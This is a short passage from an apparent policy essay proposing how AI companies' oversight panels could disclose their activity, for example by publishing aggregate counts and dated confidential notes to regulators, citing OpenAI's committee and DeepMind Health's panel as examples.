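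The panel can publish numbers at once and details later, since an AI company will object that some of these records would reveal its plans or help attackers. OpenAI's committee, for example, could report that it made 40 requests in a year, that the company refused three, and that two members voted against one release, without naming the model. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI for specific numbers on the committee's resources so that outsiders can follow them from year to year. When a company drops a plan, the panel could give a regulator a dated, confidential note and publish it after a fixed period, perhaps two years. Members could then claim credit for advice that stopped a product before launch, and outsiders could check the claim against the note's date.

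Good records don't require a large staff, as DeepMind Health's part-time panel showed with its two reports.
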